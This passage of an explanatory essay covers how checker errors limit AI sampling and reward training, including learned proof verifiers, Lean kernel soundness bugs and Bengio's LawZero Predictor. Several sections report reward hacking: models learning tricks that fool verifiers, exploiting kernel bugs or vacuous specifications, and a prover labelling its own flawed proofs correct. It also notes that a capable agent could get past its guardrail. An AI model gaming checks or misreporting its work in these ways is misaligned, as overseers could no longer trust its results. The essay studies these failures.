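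A first version of the experiment wouldn't need new training. OpenAI and Anthropic both produce a purely predictive model as a step in making each reward-trained one. They could give that earlier model a few worked examples in its prompt, connect it to Lean, and run it on problems that the finished model has solved. Three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation for each of the 372 October families would come to about 1,100 hours. A company that spends millions of dollars on a single theorem might be able to afford even a hundred times that.

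A good score would be strong evidence for Bengio's position, but a poor one would be ambiguous, because the base model might just have failed to follow instructions. Neither company has published such a test. They may not have run it, since a weaker version of a model they already have is of little commercial use, or they may have run it and seen nothing worth reporting.

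## What changes when there is no exact checker

If a purely predictive model matched AlphaProof in Lean, that would show it can write at least one valid proof among its attempts, which Lean's kernel can then identify. No program can do the same for a theory of a disease, an election forecast or a plan for a new factory. An experiment can rule out one theory without proving another, nobody can grade a forecast until the event is over, and people can usually carry out a plan only once. In these subjects a system has to rely on a judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers, which makes sampling many attempts much less useful.

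### Rare right answers and a 1% error rate

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's attempts is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the checker accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. A million attempts would give ten times as many of each, so the share of right answers would still be about 9%.

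In general, let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right, $t$ the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. In Lean, $f$ is almost exactly zero, so an accepted proof is valid even if the model rarely writes a valid one. The table shows the share for two less reliable checkers, both of which accept every right answer.

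| Chance that an attempt is right | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 0.01% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 50.0% |

For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the checker's error rate must be at most about a ninth of the model's success rate. Harder problems therefore need a more accurate checker, but they are usually harder to check too.

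This changes the dispute over reward training, because developers without an exact checker have more reason to want a model that is usually right. In Lean, raising a model's success rate from 0.1% to 10% only saves computation. With a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers, it also raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 9% to 92%, and the weaker model can't make up that difference by sampling more. But this calculation assumes that $f$ stays at 1%, and training a model against a flawed checker can raise $f$.

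### Choosing by votes and by tests

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*. The share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as they increased the number of attempts by four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system scored 43%. Where no program could check the answers, they had to choose among them by majority vote or with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. Both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

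*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting converges to a limit set by the model's distribution of answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 40% of the time. The right answer sometimes wins a vote among five samples but almost never wins among 5,000. Weighting each vote by a reward model's score can make extra samples help. If the right answer gets an average weight of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.5, their average weighted votes per sample are 0.24 and 0.20, so the right answer becomes more likely to win as samples are added.

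Programmers can check a program automatically by running it on test cases, but tests miss bugs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much this matters in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. For each task in the programming benchmark HumanEval, they sampled at least 200 programs per model, kept those that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and ran them on a much larger hidden set of tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

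Weaker models wrote more of these false passes. For some of them, the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, then a strong model, so they could not match GPT-4o however many programs they wrote. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have removed much of it.

The share of false passes also grew with the number of attempts, which cancels out of the formula above. Stroebl and colleagues explain that models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks. For example, a model might get one task right half the time and another once in 1,000 attempts, with a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers. With one attempt at each task, about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong on average. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer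 to each task, about 46% are wrong.

Wrong answers also do harm. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized a false pass four times as much as they rewarded a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. With higher penalties, it was best to make no attempts. Their experiments covered only programming and used models that are now old. A stronger model would start higher in the table above, but the same formula would limit it.

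### Learned verifiers for written proofs

Developers have since trained models to judge proofs written in ordinary language, without translating them into Lean. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a verifier that lists a proof's faults, then scores it 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, and training rewarded the verifier for coming close to their scores.

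The verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while citing a fault that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults existed, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

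Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to reward a model for writing proofs. When that model had to write a proof and judge it in the same answer, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so they based about a quarter of its reward on how accurately it assessed its own proof. As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples to learn from. They got these by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier confirm any faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process entirely replaced human scoring.

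For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human scored 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work. A learned verifier can therefore be reliable on olympiad mathematics. DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

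Repeated checks help only if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, where one attempt in 1,000 is right, two independent checks would each accept 1% of wrong answers, so both would accept 0.01%. About 91% of the answers that passed both would be right. But suppose that half of the wrong answers accepted by a single check contain a fault that the verifier never detects. Repeated checks would then still accept at least 0.5% of wrong answers, so at most about 17% of accepted answers would be right, even after 64 checks. Checks by one network probably miss many of the same faults.

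Strict checking can also reject good proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it. If each pass independently rejected 5% of valid proofs, eight passes would all accept a valid proof 66% of the time, and 64 passes would do so only 4% of the time. The verifier beat GPT-5.5 but is still far from exact. It scores 82.1 out of 100 on a version of F1, a measure that counts both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

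Shao and colleagues trained both the verifier and the proof writer by reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that prediction is enough. LawZero's Predictor could learn from the same expert scores, but its objective would be different. Suppose experts would give 60% of proofs of a certain kind a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The DeepSeek verifier earns its highest expected reward by always giving these proofs a 1, whereas the Predictor should answer 0.6, which would be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a proof.

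### Lean can be wrong too

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement itself may be wrong. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives the example of a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are natural numbers and $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to zero and $n$ to 3 refutes the statement. This mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because a prover will find the easy proof. The same problem occurs in software verification when a model writes its own specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can earn the reward with weak or vacuous specifications. For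 instance, if a specification requires only that a sorting program return a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

A formal proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

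The kernel can have bugs as well. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (Leo de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel did not check certain parameters in some complicated definitions of data types. Someone could hide an invalid expression there and use it to prove any statement, including a false one. The Lean team released a fix within days.

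The false disproof also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed. De Moura described such cases two days later. An OpenAI cybersecurity system had found more bugs in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

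Some bugs lie outside the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found one in a function that cuts up strings, and its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks next to a nonsensical proof.

In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. The compiler that builds con-leche could still have bugs, so another kernel implements the same algorithm in a different programming language. Several quite different programs would now have to accept an invalid proof, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. But de Moura says the current way of running external kernels won't scale to the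 billion-line libraries that some people have proposed.

Buzzard recommends four tests for Lean code, especially code written by AI, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes in full. They are whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the official kernel. The first test requires somebody to understand the mathematics. Computers can do most of the work in the other three, although even compiling can be difficult. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

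A bug in Lean's kernel differs from a random 1% error rate because ordinary wrong proofs still almost never pass, but a proof that exploits the bug can get any statement accepted. A frozen model that imitates human proofs is very unlikely to write such an exploit by chance. If a reward-trained prover found one during training, it could earn the reward on every practice problem, so training would strongly reinforce it. Training like AlphaProof's therefore depends more on a sound kernel than sampling from a frozen model does.

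### Search and training against the same flawed checker

Search and reward training can both produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. In the first example, a prover that samples until the checker accepts returns a right answer 9% of the time. A model trained once, by ideal conditioning, to predict the accepted answers would also be right 9% of the time, but with only one attempt. If an exact checker later became available, the trained model would find a right answer after about 11 attempts on average, compared with 1,000 for the original model.

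Reward training does more damage when one trick works on many problems. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts use a trick that always fools the checker. On problems the model solves half the time, the accepted answers include 50 right ones for every trick. On problems it solves once in 1,000 attempts, they include ten tricks for every right answer. Practice on hard problems would mostly teach the trick, which the model could then use on easy problems too. In Lean, by contrast, hard practice problems are valuable because any accepted proof teaches valid mathematics.

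Search leaves the model unchanged, so a developer who discovers a flaw in the checker can replace it and search again. After reward training, the model keeps writing answers that suit the old checker until somebody retrains it or restores an earlier copy.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this effect in training on medical and scientific questions, where a verifier marked answers against a list of criteria. The stronger of two verifiers agreed with a reference panel on 92% of judgements. But when this verifier judged that the model had just learned to meet a criterion, the panel disagreed 15% to 21% of the time in medicine and 19% to 28% in science. These shares didn't rise over time, so the model wasn't getting steadily better at fooling the verifier, but a substantial part of its apparent progress was false throughout.

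*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses an artificial task in which the right answer is known exactly. A model receives six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair, but the verifier checks only the last pair. A model that gets the last pair right and fills in the other ten digits at random gets the whole answer right only once in 1,024 attempts. It still earns the full reward every time, so the reward doesn't train it to get the other digits right. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) suggests auditing a verifier before training against it, to catch known weaknesses such as giving credit for padding. Developers can then fix the weaknesses they thought to test for, but the model may still find others during training.

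These results matter for LawZero's plan to hold the generator to a looser safety standard because a neutral judge evaluates its arguments. The plan is reasonable when the judge is Lean's kernel, but a neural network judge makes errors, and a strong generator that tries thousands of arguments can find them even if the judge is neutral. Bengio accepts this and has called the fully adversarial case "hopeless". He told 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than its guardrail, the part of the system that blocks harmful actions, could get past it much as people jailbreak chatbots.

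He proposes two remedies. One is for the Predictor to estimate its confidence in each of its answers and reject questions where that confidence is low. Suppose this removed 90% of the wrong answers that our example checker accepts and 20% of the right ones. The share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 9% to 44%. But this requires the Predictor to have low confidence in its wrong answers, and a deceptive argument would raise its confidence in them.

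The other remedy is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that training never pushes the agent towards cases where the guardrail is unreliable. This would rule out using a generator that another company trained with reward. LawZero could safely accept that generator's proofs in Lean, but outside mathematics it would have much more reason to control how the generator was trained.

### From theorems to contested subjects

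Bengio doesn't expect anyone to build an exact checker for psychology or politics. He thinks the Predictor can learn from mathematics, programs and measurements what it means for a statement to be true, and then apply that to other subjects.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the verified results in the training data matter mainly because they teach the network the form that LawZero reserves for facts. A theorem has nothing to do with human psychology, but the network can learn from it how to express that something is true, rather than that someone said it. People could then use the same form to ask about psychology. Bengio said the method wouldn't work without any verified facts.

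When the training data contains a claim, the Predictor also has to estimate whether the claim is true, as part of explaining why somebody made it. Suppose several economists write that a tax cut raised employment. The tax cut may have raised employment, or the economists may share a political view or have relied on the same faulty survey. Each explanation predicts other data, such as payroll records or what the economists wrote about earlier tax cuts. Bengio expects explanations about the world to predict the data better than explanations about who repeated whom, as in science. He also expects them to work better in new situations, because causes such as physical laws stay the same when circumstances change.

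Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, could imagine the approach carrying over well to psychology, but he could also see it "completely falling apart". He added that scholars in the humanities would object to a database of settled facts, because the most interesting questions are the contested ones. Bengio replied that a small share of errors among the facts would make little difference, and that theorems and program outputs are easy to get right. If the method failed on contested subjects, he said, the Predictor would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, with wide confidence intervals. He regards that as the right behaviour when the system can't determine the answer.

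Besides giving vague answers, the Predictor could be confidently wrong, because it might learn the wrong meaning of "true". In mathematics, "verified by a program", "accepted by experts" and "true" almost always describe the same statements, so a network could learn any of the three meanings and do equally well on that data. On contested subjects, however, experts can agree and still be mistaken. Bengio's requirement that explanations fit together would count against some of the wrong meanings, but a consistent account of what experts believe could also satisfy it. He acknowledges that his design doesn't completely solve the problem of getting an AI system to report what it internally represents as true.

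Wiblin also doubted that understanding facts would make a system good at practical tasks. He said that a year or two earlier, models with a great deal of scientific knowledge had struggled to use a web page and needed a lot of extra training to do so. Bengio answered, as he had about experiments, that the Predictor could learn from records of other agents' actions. This may work for routine tasks that leave many such records. But a plan for something new has few close precedents, and searching for the plan with the highest predicted chance of success would tend to select plans whose chances the Predictor has overestimated.

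Forecasting is easier to test. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that developers could train a model to predict past events using only data from before they happened. One outcome can't show whether a 60% forecast was accurate, but evaluators can collect 1,000 such forecasts and check whether about 600 of the events occurred. They can also test whether the model does better than always forecasting the average rate. A good record on events that happened after the training data ends would be better evidence for Bengio's account than a high score in Lean, where the kernel checks every proof.
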